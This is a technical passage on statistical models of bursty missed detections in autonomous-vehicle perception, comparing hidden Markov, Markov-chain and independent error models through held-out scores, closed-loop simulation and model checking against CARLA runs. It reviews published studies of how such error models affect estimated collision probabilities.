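Correlated residuals don't show which of the model's assumptions is wrong. *Uncovering ecological state dynamics with hidden Markov models* (2020) gives two possible reasons why a model reproduces autocorrelation poorly: the time spent in a state may not follow a geometric distribution, or observations within a state may depend on one another. The second would apply to a detector whose misses persist from frame to frame even within a bad spell. Simulation can test directly whether the model reproduces the feature of interest. The R package *hmmTMB*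 (2022) computes any user-defined statistic for the real data and for many datasets simulated from the fitted model. Here the statistic could be the number of bursts that exceed the reaction margin.

### How many independent frames a log is worth

Every score so far is an average over frames, and neighbouring frames partly repeat each other. The variance of the observed miss rate, $\bar x$, is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of frames, divided by $n^2$:

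$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{m(1-m)}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho(k)\right].$$

If the log is much longer than the memory, the factor $1-k/n$ is close to 1 wherever $\rho(k)$ matters. The bracket then shows how many times larger the variance is than for independent frames. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_k\rho(k)}.$$

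In the worked example, $\rho(k)=0.64\times0.895^k$, so the autocorrelations add up to 5.44 and the denominator is 11.9. Therefore, 10,000 frames estimate the miss rate about as precisely as 840 independent frames would.

Suppose the detector misses 500 of those 10,000 frames. The usual 95% binomial interval is 4.6% to 5.4%, and the corrected one is 3.5% to 6.5%. To make the corrected interval as narrow as the usual one, an engineer would need about 119,000 frames, or 3.3 hours with one object in view at ten frames a second.

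The correction depends on the burst model. Autocorrelation decays faster in the observed chain with the same $m$ and $a$, so using that chain would give an effective size of 2,700 and an interval that is too narrow. For the detector that never registers 2.9% of cars, the autocorrelation stays at 0.57 throughout an encounter, so a hundred encounters of 100 frames each provide only as much information as about 170 independent frames.

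The effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. It is 840 frames for the overall miss rate, but information about the bad spells comes from the spells themselves, and the same 10,000 frames contain about 50 of them.

Estimating the sum of autocorrelations is also unreliable, because many small, noisy values at long lags can add up to a large error. Resampling whole drives avoids this estimate. The engineer draws as many drives as in the original set, at random with replacement, recalculates the miss rate or the difference in loss, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Each drive keeps its own bursts, weather and any glare that hides several cars at once, so the method needs no model of how these are related. It does assume that the drives are independent. With only a handful of drives the interval tends to be too narrow,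 and even a hundred drives on the same road in the same week are weak evidence about other places.

Werling and colleagues avoid the problem of correlation between frames by counting one trial per demand on the component. In their introductory example, each sensor faces 1,000 representative encounters with a pedestrian and fails if it doesn't detect the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. A sensor that never fails in these encounters gets an estimated failure probability of 1/1,002, however many frames they contain. This per-encounter probability fits a safety requirement better than a per-frame miss rate does, but it doesn't measure how long misses last, and the encounters must be independent.

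### Ordinary frames dominate the score

A model can have a better likelihood without giving a better failure probability. In the worked example, 93% of frames follow two straight detections, and these frames account for nearly two-thirds of the hidden-state model's loss. For a controller that fails after eight straight misses, the failure probability depends most on the chance of another miss during a burst, which the chain underestimates. Correcting the chain's forecast after two misses improves the average loss by only 0.001 nats per frame, about 9% of the hidden-state model's gain over the chain when both use at most the last two outcomes. A model that predicted isolated misses slightly better could make up that amount and still get long bursts wrong.

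Many of the errors that do contribute are harmless. In the 2026 study by Kaul and colleagues, between 65% and 93% of perception errors on nuScenes and Argoverse 2 fell below the chosen criticality thresholds. Kaul and colleagues count each missed or phantom object once, however long the error lasts, so these percentages are not shares of frames. The threshold for a missed object is a required deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. BEVFusion missed 3,865 cars on nuScenes for at least part of their time in view, and 919 of those misses were critical by this measure.

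An engineer can restrict the score to safety-relevant frames, such as those in which an object ahead would require hard braking. The forward algorithm still runs through every frame to keep its history, but only the selected frames contribute to the loss. The selection has to depend on the true scene, not the detector's output, because if the engineer scored only frames with misses, a model that always forecast a miss would get the best score. Kaul and colleagues calculate required braking only for frames with errors, so the engineer would also have to calculate it for objects that the detector found.

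The number of critical misses depends heavily on how relevance is defined. Kaul and colleagues' main collision filter allows for a wide range of possible movements and keeps 98% of missed objects. A tighter filter, which follows one predicted path for each vehicle, keeps 2%. Across the three systems they tested on nuScenes, this reduces the number of critical misses from 2,946 to 47. Filtering by time to collision would select different cases. Among missed objects that required braking harder than 3 m/s², 42% never came within two seconds of a collision at constant speed. Kaul and colleagues consider their scores suitable for finding cases to examine but not for safety certification.

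A more direct score tests how well each model predicts the dangerous event, in which the detector fails in all of the last eight frames where detection would still allow the car to stop. For each encounter, the engineer computes each model's probability of this event and scores it against the outcome with the same logarithmic loss. In the worked example, the hidden-state model's expected advantage over the chain on this score is 0.0023 nats per encounter, so a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 1,300 separate encounters on average.

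### Published predictive comparisons

The published comparisons closest to this method concern errors in measured position. In *Statistical Sensor Modelling for Autonomous Driving Using Autoregressive Input-Output HMMs*, Listo Zec, Mohammadiha and Schliep modelled a Volvo sensor system that combines radar and camera, using a roof-mounted lidar as the reference. They fitted three hidden Markov models to the error in each object's distance ahead, using about 12,000 tracks, and tested them on about 2,000 others. All three models had four states, a number the team chose by trial on a smaller dataset because common penalised criteria often select too many.

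The plain model draws each error independently given the state. The two autoregressive models also use the previous error and inputs such as the car's own speed. In the full version, the inputs change the switching probabilities as well.

| Model | Held-out log-likelihood | Distance, errors | Distance, frame-to-frame changes | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58,000 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
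| Autoregressive, fixed switching | 113,000 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Autoregressive, input-dependent switching | 103,000 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The two middle columns give the Jensen–Shannon distance between real and simulated values, which is 0 for identical distributions. Both autoregressive models had nearly twice the log-likelihood of the plain model, so a hidden state alone did not capture how slowly these errors change. Listo Zec and colleagues call the full model the best, although the version with fixed switching has a log-likelihood about 5 nats per track higher. They report only totals, without differences by drive or uncertainty intervals. None of the three models treats errors as independent.

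*Recurrent Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks for Autonomous Driving Sensor Modelling*, by Arnelid, Listo Zec and Mohammadiha, compares the full model with a recurrent neural network trained to generate realistic error sequences. The data came from four days of driving on European roads, with tracks averaging 197 frames. The network reduced the distance between distributions from 0.130 to 0.082, the distance for frame-to-frame changes from 0.150 to 0.110, and the root mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.50. The paper reports no likelihood. Its results also show that squared error is a poor guide to realism. A network trained only to minimise average error had the lowest root mean squared error, 0.39, but the worst distances, 0.342 and 0.550. That network stays near the average and leaves out the fluctuations that a simulation needs.

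A third model from the same line of work forecasts a full probability distribution for the next error. Johansson (2021), in *Machine Learning Based Methods for Virtual Validation of Autonomous Driving*, used over 9,000 tracks for training and evaluation and reports that this model beat both predecessors, which he had to reimplement, on every measure. For one measure, an "empirical likelihood", he simulates many error sequences for the same scenario, estimates the distribution of errors at each moment and scores the real error against it. He notes that this ignores how each error depends on the previous one. In the worked example, this measure would give the independent, observed-chain and hidden-state models the same score, since all three simulate misses at the same 5% rate at every moment.

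These three studies provide little information about misses. A position error can be calculated only when the production sensor and the lidar report the same object, so frames in which the sensor reported nothing have no error to model.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared two models of missed detections. They injected faults into camera images in a simulation that combined CARLA with the Autoware driving software. Their model was a form of Hawkes process, in which an event temporarily raises the rate of later events, and their memoryless baseline was a Poisson process, in which misses occur independently at a constant rate. They fitted both to the first nine time units of each run, predicted the number of misses in the tenth and repeated this 30 times. The Hawkes model's average error was lower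 than the baseline's by 15.3% for distorted images, 53.5% for noisy ones and 34.2% for damaged ones.

But in this Hawkes model, faulty images raise the miss rate, while earlier misses have no effect on it. The model also uses the times of the faulty images, which the Poisson process does not. A state-dependent independent model with a higher miss rate during image faults might have done as well, but Pan and colleagues did not try one. A count of misses also does not show whether they were consecutive.

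| Study | Predicted quantity | Held-out data | Independent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listo Zec and colleagues | Position error | About 2,000 tracks | None |
| Arnelid and colleagues | Position error | About 2,000 tracks | None |
| Johansson | Position error | Part of over 9,000 tracks | None |
| Pan and colleagues | Number of misses | Last tenth of simulated runs | Constant rate only |

The missing baseline, a state-dependent model with independent errors, would be easy to add. *Learning Conditional Error Model for Simulated Time-Series Data* describes a neural network whose error distribution depends on the object's current state, such as its distance, and on its past errors. Refitting such a network without the past errors would give an equally flexible baseline, and the difference in held-out loss between the two versions would measure how much past errors help predict the current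 one.

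## Simulation experiments that change only the error model

Held-out scores measure a model's forecasts on recordings, where the vehicle's path is already fixed, but in a closed-loop simulation the errors can change the path. To measure the effect of memory in the errors, an engineer runs the same scenarios several times with the same simulator and controller, changing only the source of the missed detections.

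### Five sources of errors

| Source of errors | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Constant-rate independent model | Misses at the right overall rate |
| State-dependent independent model | Variation with distance, occlusion and other known conditions |
| Observed Markov chain | Dependence on the previous frame's outcome |
| Hidden-state model | Dependence on an unseen condition that lasts for several frames |
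| Actual perception system | Everything the models leave out |

The difference in failure probability between neighbouring rows measures the effect of what the lower row adds, provided that the lower row keeps everything in the rows above. The miss rates of the chain and the hidden-state model must therefore vary with distance and occlusion just as the state-dependent model's do. Otherwise, moving to the chain adds memory and removes the effect of distance at the same time.

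The fair baseline for a hidden-state model is the state-dependent model, because in a comparison with the constant-rate model, the effects of distance can be mistaken for effects of memory. Suppose a detector misses 60% of frames when an obstacle is between 30 and 50 metres away and 6.7% otherwise, and each outcome is independent given the distance. A quarter of the frames in the log fall in that range, so the overall miss rate is 20%. The controller fails if perception misses all eight frames in which braking would still help, and the obstacle is always 30 to 50 metres away in those frames. The true failure probability is $0.6^8$, or 1.7%.

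The state-dependent model gives the correct 1.7%. The constant-rate model gives $0.2^8$, or 0.00026%, which is too low by a factor of about 6,600. A hidden-state model that ignores distance could treat the difficult range as a bad state that lasts 25 frames on average. It would give 0.32%, which is too low by a factor of five. The hidden-state model would therefore be much more accurate than the constant-rate model, even though these errors have no memory.

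### What has to stay the same

Miss rates must be matched carefully because the vehicle's behaviour affects which frames occur. Suppose perception misses an object in 40% of frames beyond 40 metres and in 2% of nearer ones. A car that brakes early and stops 45 metres away has an overall miss rate of 40%, but driving closer would lower that rate by adding frames in which misses are rare. Two error models with identical rates at every distance can therefore have different overall rates in closed loop. The engineer should match the rates at each distance on one fixed set of recordings and report the overall rates in simulation as an outcome of the experiment.

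The error model's time step must also match the interval between the labels it was fitted to. For example, if a chain is fitted to labels half a second apart and its bursts average two labels, the average burst lasts one second. A simulator that advances the same chain ten times a second would shorten the average burst to 0.2 seconds without changing the miss rate.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) considers two classes of perception error, misdetection and measurement noise. A test of burst models concerns only misdetection, so all four models need the same measurement noise. The actual perception system makes its own position errors and also reports phantom objects. An engineer can run the simulation once with the system's full output and once with a misses-only version, in which the network's output determines whether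 each object is detected but the controller receives the object's true position. Comparing the hidden-state model with the misses-only version then tests only how well it models misses.

Runs without perception errors show how the controller behaves by itself. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Apollo's planner could not safely handle a pedestrian standing in the road even with little or no perception error. Larger position errors made no visible difference in that scenario, and a better error model would not have changed the result.

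*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) shows that an experiment this controlled is practical with a real detector. It used 155 routes in CARLA that require braking for vehicles, pedestrians or bicycles, with three traffic seeds (starting values for the simulator's random numbers) per route. A route follower steered and set the target speed without information about other road users. The perception pipelines used the same camera, detector network and braking controller, and differed only in where in the image they ran the detector. The outcomes included missed braking episodes, unnecessary hard braking and preventable collisions.

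Replacing those pipelines with the five error sources would turn the experiment into a test of burst models, with 465 runs per source. The three runs on each route have much in common, so the engineer should estimate sampling error by resampling whole routes. Using the same random seeds for every source removes some of the variation between scenarios, but only until the vehicles behave differently and the traffic reacts to them.

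### When a hidden-state model wins

A hidden-state model gives better safety conclusions than the baseline if three conditions hold on scenarios not used for fitting. First, its failure probability agrees with the reference probability, while the baseline's does not. Second, the two models' failure probabilities differ by more than sampling error can explain. Third, the system meets the required safety level according to the baseline's probability but not the reference probability, or the reverse.

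The tolerance for agreement, such as a factor of two, should be chosen in advance, because a small experiment can make every model appear to agree. In the worked example from earlier sections, the probability of eight straight misses is 0.44% in the hidden-state model and 0.13% in the observed chain. If the hidden-state model is right, 500 runs with the actual perception system will produce about two collisions. Two collisions in 500 runs are compatible with any probability from 0.05% to 1.4%, a range that includes both models' figures. It takes about 2,100 runs to have an 80% chance of rejecting the chain. Showing that the hidden-state figure is correct to within a factor of two takes about 20 collisions, or 4,500 runs.

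The independent model is much easier to reject. It gives eight straight misses a probability of $3.9\times10^{-11}$, so a single collision caused by such a run of misses would rule it out, and 680 simulation runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

Simulations that run a real network are slow. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) measured 1.64 seconds per frame for a simulated lidar and a detector on a laptop processor. Their surrogate, a small network that imitates the detector's output, took 0.087 seconds per frame, including the simulator's computation. At those speeds, 2,100 approaches of 200 frames each would take eight days with the detector and ten hours with the surrogate.

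Near misses are more common than collisions and can reveal differences sooner. In the stop-and-go simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, missed detections raised the share of runs with a gap below one metre from 2.3% to 34.6%. Collisions were less frequent in these simulations than in the highway ones. A model that predicts near misses correctly may still be wrong about collisions, so it is easier to reject a model using near misses than to confirm one.

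In the worked example, replacing the observed chain with the hidden-state model changes the verdict only for limits between 0.13% and 0.44%. With a limit of 0.2%, the system would pass under the chain and fail under the hidden-state model. It would pass under both models with a limit of 1% and fail under both with a limit of 0.1%. If the chain also beats the state-dependent baseline and agrees with the reference, the experiment supports including memory in the error model but gives no reason to prefer a hidden state.

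It is easy to mistake a more cautious error model for a more accurate one. If the real system fails more often than the independent model predicts, any change that raises the computed failure probability looks like an improvement. For example, an engineer could make the independent model match the hidden-state model's 0.44% probability of eight straight misses, but only by raising its miss rate from 5% to 51%.

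| Failure occurs if perception misses | Hidden-state | Independent, 51% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| all 8 frames | 0.44% | 0.44% |
| all 14 frames | 0.067% | 0.0075% |
| at least 1 of 8 frames | 15.3% | 99.7% |

The inflated model matches the reference in the case used to tune it, but it underestimates the failure probability for a longer margin and greatly overestimates it for a controller that cannot tolerate a single miss. An accurate model should match the reference in all three cases. The test therefore needs at least one requirement for which clustering lowers the failure probability, because inflating the model would then make its estimate worse.

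A deliberately conservative model, like those of Cleaveland and colleagues, can serve its purpose even if a less conservative one gives a failure probability closer to the reference. An engineer should therefore report the signed difference from the reference as well as the verdict.

### Gap length and detection frequency in Apollo

The car-following experiment in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* directly varied the error model's memory. Piazzoni, Slavik and their co-authors ran Apollo 3.5's planner in the LGSVL driving simulator and bypassed Apollo's perception software. The car ahead drove towards a red traffic light at an average of 7, 10 or 15 metres per second, and a two-state Markov chain hid it from the planner at intervals.

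The team varied the steady-state probability (the long-run share of time in a given state) from 0 to 1 and the mean stay (the average time before the chain switches state) up to ten seconds. They ran each experiment at least 30 times. The share of runs without a collision rose with detection frequency up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection had a much stronger effect, and the planner could avoid a collision even at a low detection frequency if the gaps were short enough.

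One likely reason for the plateau is that runs with the same detection frequency had gaps of very different lengths. If the car ahead goes undetected for several seconds, extra detections before and after that gap don't help the planner during it.

Keeping the steady-state probability fixed while changing the mean stay directly tests the effect of adding memory to a constant-rate model, so the experiment is good evidence that memory can change the outcome for this planner. But the published plots show results against the detection frequency and longest gap in each run rather than the chosen settings. The outcome can influence both quantities, for example when a collision ends a run before a longer gap can occur. Comparing success rates by setting would avoid this problem.

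The experiment can't show which setting resembles a real detector, because it used hand-chosen parameters and included no comparison with runs using Apollo's actual perception system. Thirty runs are also too few to assess rare failures, since 30 collision-free runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision probability of up to 9.5%.

### Markov errors in a drone simulator

Samal, Walton and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison between error models with and without memory in *A Markovian Error Model for False Negatives in DNN-based Perception-Driven Control Systems*. They argue that it is a poor assumption that a network's errors on video are independent, because consecutive images are not independent. In their Markov model, an error in one frame makes errors in the next frames more likely. According to the abstract, this model estimated control performance in a drone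 simulator better than a model with independent errors did.

Samal and colleagues describe a burst as lowering the sample rate of the control command. At ten frames a second, an isolated miss makes the controller wait 0.2 seconds between detections instead of 0.1. A burst of five misses makes it wait 0.6 seconds, during which the drone may have moved a long way. An independent model with the same miss rate produces mostly short waits.

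This result supports the use of memory, but the abstract omits the effect size, the detector, the training data and the reference against which the two estimates were judged. The claim of a "better" estimate would be strongest if the reference came from runs with the real network in the loop. The abstract also describes the rival model as independent and identically distributed, which normally implies a constant miss rate. If the drone's distance from its target changed during the flights, a model with independent errors but a state-dependent miss rate might have achieved some or all of the same improvement.

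The abstract's claim is also about control performance rather than failure probability, so it does not establish whether the Markov model would change a judgment that a system is safe or unsafe.

In a later doctoral dissertation from the same research group at the University of Nebraska, Muvva (2025) uses a hidden Markov model for another purpose, to smooth over a detector's misses before the drone's controller acts. This can make the controller more tolerant of bursts, but it doesn't test whether simulated misses resemble real ones. A comparison of error models should keep the smoothing in the controller and use each model to generate the raw detections.

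The dissertation also introduces 30,000 images of aerial and ground vehicles, including 7,500 sequential frames intended for training Markov models that recover from perception failures. If the detector behaved like the one in the worked example, 7,500 frames would contain about 37 bad spells. That would be enough to roughly estimate how long bad spells last, but not to precisely estimate the probabilities of rare long ones.

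### Sensor models fitted to nuScenes

In their later study, Piazzoni and colleagues replaced the hand-chosen parameters with ones fitted to nuScenes. They made separate models for a front camera, for lidar, and for camera, lidar and radar combined, and tested each in three scenarios with Apollo 5.0 in the SVL simulator. In the first scenario, a pedestrian steps onto the road after the vehicle has driven 400 metres. In the second, the vehicle catches up with a car moving at 7 metres per second. The third combines both. They ran each of the nine pairings of model and scenario 500 times, and each scenario another 250 times with error-free perception.

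Piazzoni and colleagues consider a distance below one metre as severe as a collision. The table shows the share of runs in which the distance fell below one metre.

| Sensors | Pedestrian | Car ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model failed with the pedestrian because its position errors were so large that the planner did not predict the collision. It detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two models did, so misses do not explain the failures. The camera model did better in the combined scenario because the extra car made the vehicle drive more slowly.

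This experiment changes the sensors, which alters miss rates, persistence and position errors together, so it can't isolate the effect of memory. It also can't test a hidden state, because all three models are sets of observed chains. Piazzoni and colleagues did not include a version with independent errors or run the actual perception system in the simulator as a reference.

The persistence of misses also comes partly from the fitting method. Where a zone has little data, the method pulls its parameters towards the average of neighbouring zones, and a zone with no data takes that average. This is reasonable when the detector behaves similarly in adjacent zones, but the simulated bursts in a zone with no data are then not based on misses recorded there.

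An independent version would be simple to build, because the engineer only needs to give each zone the same miss rate after a detection as after a miss. Testing it would take another 4,500 runs, but most would probably add little information, because the six results for lidar and combined sensors are already at zero and position errors dominate the camera result with the pedestrian. The camera results near 60% could change more. With 500 runs per version, a difference of about six percentage points would exceed sampling error.

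### A model without memory beside a real detector

The 2021 experiments by Sadeghi and colleagues include an actual detector and a state-dependent model with independent errors, both of which the studies of memory lack. The model is a surrogate for the detector. It computes the probability that the detector finds an object from quantities such as the object's position, orientation and occlusion, and it also generates position errors. It treats each frame separately, with no memory of earlier misses.

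The main test used a lidar detector called CenterPoint and the CARLA leaderboard, a set of urban and highway driving tasks. The planner followed a fixed path and braked for vehicles and pedestrians.

| Measure | Actual detector | Surrogate | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Pedestrian collisions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average route completion | 81.9% | 93.9% | 91.4% |
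| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |

The surrogate has no memory, yet its number of vehicle collisions was very close to the detector's. This is the strongest reason to use a state-dependent model as the baseline, because a hidden-state model would have little room to improve on this measure. But there were so few collisions that the true ratio of the surrogate's count to the detector's could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5, even if the collisions were independent.

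The median time between collisions was shorter with the actual detector. Persistent misses could explain this, but so could phantom objects, which the surrogate does not produce. The detector reported street furniture as obstacles, which disrupted planning on some routes and contributed to the lower completion rate. A run with the actual detector's misses but not its phantom objects would help separate the two explanations.

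A simpler test shows why the overall miss rate must match. A fast car changes lane and reveals a parked car, and the planner has to brake. With the actual detector, the planner braked hardest 13.5 seconds into the scenario, at full force, and the surrogate reproduced both. With a logistic regression model, another memoryless model of misses, the strongest braking was 52% of full force, at 15.8 seconds. On the test data, the detector found 48% of objects, the surrogate 53% and the logistic model only 24%. The difference in braking could therefore come from the wrong overall rate, from misses at the wrong moments, or from position errors, which the logistic model leaves out.

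Sadeghi and colleagues did not include a chain or a hidden-state model in these tests. They note that Mitra and colleagues had evaluated an autoregressive error model, in which current errors depend on earlier ones, by visually comparing the vehicle's behaviour with error-free driving. That comparison can show that errors affect the vehicle's behaviour, but not that the model's errors match those of the real perception system.

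Modelling occlusion better can strengthen the baseline further. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (Zhu and Feng, 2025) predicts lidar misses from the positions and sizes of surrounding vehicles and an estimate of how many laser rays reach the target. A lorry can hide a car for many frames, so this model can produce long bursts of misses without using earlier outcomes. The detector it imitates missed about 25% of vehicles in the paper's CARLA data and 33% in nuScenes.

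Zhu and Feng tested the model in two traffic applications, adaptive signal control and the reconstruction of vehicle paths. They report results very close to those from the real lidar detector and substantially different from those of simpler models. The tests measured quantities such as traffic delay, not collision probability, but the results suggest that a hidden-state model should be compared with a baseline that includes occlusion. If the baseline has only random misses that depend on distance, the hidden state could appear to explain misses that a visible lorry caused.

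### Recent planner tests

Newer experiments still do not compare a hidden-state model, a state-dependent baseline and the actual perception system. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) gives two published planners the output of a real camera detector at 1,440 moments from 60 recorded scenarios. It starts a fresh copy of each planner for every version of the detections, because one planner, PDM-Closed, carries information over from earlier frames. This makes the versions comparable at each moment but removes the effect of earlier misses on the planner. The evaluation is also open-loop, so a wrong decision doesn't change the next image.

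The source of errors mattered even in this restricted test. When the detections followed a profile based on KITTI, both planners responded at enough moments to compare their rankings. With real detector outcomes, the simpler planner, IDM, responded at too few moments for that comparison. A modelled error profile can therefore make a planner appear more sensitive to perception than the real detector's output does, even when the two sources do not differ in memory.

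*REINS* (2026) tests trajectory planners by removing 5% of the frames in a highway simulation. The collision rate rose from 5.67% to 6.88% for its own planner and from 12.83% to 16.50% for the strongest rival, Plan-R1. The test did not cover occlusion or tracking errors. Removing the same share of frames in bursts would isolate the effect of memory in the error model on these collision rates, and would require no new detector data. An engineer would still need recordings from a detector to find out which burst lengths are realistic.

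## Model-checked probabilities compared with high-fidelity simulation

A model checker computes a failure probability without running a simulation, but it needs a finite model of the vehicle's motion as well as a model of perception errors. The probability can therefore be wrong because the motion model is inaccurate, even if the error model is accurate. To check the probability, an engineer can run the actual perception network on images from a driving simulator such as CARLA, feed its output to the controller, and count the failures.

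### Steps of the comparison

1. Fix the starting conditions, the controller and the requirement, and use the same ones in the simulator and the model. Cleaveland and colleagues, for example, define a collision in their model as any distance of 5 metres or less, while a simulated collision sensor would register only contact.
2. Fit the error model to other runs, so that the reference runs stay held out.
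3. Run the network in the loop many times and log every detection, braking command and position.
4. Put a confidence interval on the share of runs that fail.
5. Compute the model's failure probability, or its lower and upper bounds.
6. Compare the two by a rule chosen before the runs.

If the model gives a single probability, the test can require it to lie inside the reference's confidence interval. If the model gives bounds, a strict test requires them to enclose the whole interval. Bounds of 0 and 1 would always pass, so the engineer should also report how far apart the model's bounds are and whether they show that the requirement is met or violated. For example, bounds of 0.1% and 23% don't show whether a 1% limit is met, even if the reference lies between them.

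### Tracing a mismatch

One extra set of runs separates mistakes in the motion model from mistakes in the error model.

| Set of runs | Vehicle motion | Detections |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Simulator | Actual network |
| Hybrid | Simulator | Error model |
| Model checker | Finite grid | Error model |

The hybrid runs and the model checker use the same error model, so a gap between their results comes from the grid. A gap between the hybrid and reference runs comes from the error model.

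A coarse grid can greatly raise the computed failure probability, much as bursts would. A car travelling at 20 metres a second moves 2 metres per frame if perception runs ten times a second. A grid with 5-metre cells records only which cell the car is in, so after each frame the car may be in the same cell or the next one. The upper bound on failure has to assume the next one every time. On this worst path the car covers 50 metres in 10 frames, although a real car would need 25. If perception misses 60% of frames independently, the chance of no detection over the whole distance rises from 0.0003% to 0.6%. To test the motion model alone, the engineer can feed the same fixed sequence of detections and misses to the simulator and the grid. The simulated car should always be in a cell that the grid allows.

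If the error model is at fault, either its rates or its lack of memory could be the cause. Comparing the detection rate at each distance in the reference runs with the fitted rate may not show which, because in a closed loop missing memory can look like wrong rates. A car that detects the obstacle early also brakes early, so the cars that reach the last 20 metres at speed are mostly those whose perception has been failing. In the worked example from earlier sections, the detector misses 5% of all frames but about 73% of those that follow a long burst. If errors were independent given the distance, this selection would not affect the detection rate at each distance.

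Disconnecting the brakes removes the selection, because every car then passes through every distance at the same speed. If the detection rates in these runs differ from the fitted ones, the fitted rates are wrong for that speed. If they agree, the engineer can test for memory by replaying the logged outcomes to the controller, first as whole logs and then as shuffled logs, in which the outcome at each distance comes from a randomly chosen run. Shuffling preserves the detection rate at each distance but removes the memory. If the whole logs reproduce the first braking times of the reference runs and the shuffled logs don't, the error model needs memory. The replay is exact only until the car first brakes, because after that its positions no longer match the log.

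A model-checked failure probability can match the simulated one because two errors in the model cancel. Suppose a car collides if perception misses all eight frames in which braking would help. The detector misses 30% of frames, and 60% of misses are followed by another miss, so the true failure probability is $0.3\times0.6^7\approx0.84\%$. A model that assumes independent errors gives only 0.0066% for eight frames, but if a coarse grid lets the car cover the same distance in four, it gives $0.3^4=0.81\%$, which looks like an excellent match. Refining the grid would then lower the computed probability by a factor of more than 100, and the refinement would seem to have broken the model.

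### First braking, longest burst and impact speed

Comparing events before the collision makes such cancellations easier to spot. In the last example, the detector's bursts average 2.5 frames and the model's average 1.4, so an engineer would see the problem in the logs even though the failure probabilities agree. The engineer should measure the longest burst over a fixed stretch of road, such as from 50 to 30 metres before the obstacle. Otherwise a car that stops early keeps adding frames, which makes a long burst more likely.

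The time of first braking depends strongly on how much misses persist from one frame to the next. The synthetic detector of Cleaveland and colleagues detects the obstacle more often as the car gets closer. If the car moves 2 metres per frame and errors are independent, 14% of cars would still have no detection after the six frames from 50 to 40 metres. If the detection rate at each distance stays the same but misses persist as strongly as those rates allow, the figure would be 62%.

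Impact speed distinguishes between collisions that count equally in a failure rate. A car travelling at 20 metres a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it starts braking 20 metres from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at 8.9 metres a second. If it starts braking 10 metres away, the impact speed is 15.5 metres a second. A model and a simulator could have the same collision rate even if one mostly produces the slower crash and the other the faster one.

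### Emergency braking in CARLA with YOLO11

Cleaveland and colleagues compared model-checked probabilities with runs of a real object detector, a classification version of YOLO11. In their CARLA experiment, a car approaches a stationary red Toyota Prius. The controller uses the time to collision and a warning index based on the braking distance to choose between no, light and full braking. It has no memory, so it releases the brake whenever the detector misses the obstacle.

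To collect data for the error model, they drove the car towards the obstacle 500 times at a constant 6 metres a second, starting about 210 metres away, which produced 181,000 perception outcomes. To estimate the reference probability, they ran the car another 500 times with the controller active, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres a second. It crashed in 330 of these runs, which gives a collision probability of 66% with a 95% interval of 62% to 70%. The paper plots the probability of safety, so the reference value in its plots is about 34%.

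Their full method divides the distance into bins and builds an interval for the detection rate in each. It starts with a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a binomial rate. To be 95% confident in all the bins at once, the method uses a stricter level for each, which would be 99.5% with ten bins. The detection rate can also change within a bin, so the method fits a logistic curve to all the data and widens the interval by the curve's change across the bin:

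$$[\,\underline p_s-\delta_s,\ \overline p_s+\delta_s\,],\qquad \delta_s=\max_{x\in s}LR(x)-\min_{x\in s}LR(x).$$

Here $\underline p_s$ and $\overline p_s$ are the ends of the Clopper–Pearson interval for bin $s$, and $LR(x)$ is the logistic curve's detection rate at distance $x$. For the synthetic detector, a bin from 30 to 40 metres would widen the interval by 24 percentage points on each side, and a bin from 34 to 36 metres would widen it by five. Narrower bins need less widening but contain less data, so their confidence intervals are wider.

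The team compared the full method with three simpler ones, over a range of bin widths.

| Detection rates in the model | Did its bounds contain the CARLA reference? |
|---|---|
| Observed rate in each bin | Never |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals without widening | Only with narrow bins |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve | Not with narrow bins |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals with widening | At every bin width |

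Even the point-estimate model in the first row gives a range of safety probabilities, because its grid allows several next cells. In a separate test with the synthetic detector, the full method's range also contained the true value at every bin width, and still did with 70% of the widening. The logistic intervals did almost as well as the true rates in that test, but the synthetic detector is a logistic curve. YOLO11 doesn't follow a logistic curve, which probably explains why the logistic intervals failed with narrow bins in CARLA.

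### What the CARLA result implies about memory

All four models are memoryless once the vehicle's state is known. The proof that the full method is conservative works one step at a time and uses a detection probability that depends only on the current state, so it doesn't cover a detector whose misses persist for a reason outside that state, such as glare. The experiment shows that wide, state-dependent intervals were enough for this car, obstacle and starting speed, but not that YOLO11's errors were independent.

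Wide intervals can contain the correct probability even when errors have strong memory. In the synthetic detector's bin from 30 to 40 metres, the widening alone allows miss rates from about 25% to 75%, so the probability of five straight misses could range from 0.1% to 23%. Independent errors with a 50% miss rate give 3%. An observed chain with the same miss rate, in which 80% of misses are followed by another, gives 20%, which is still within the range.

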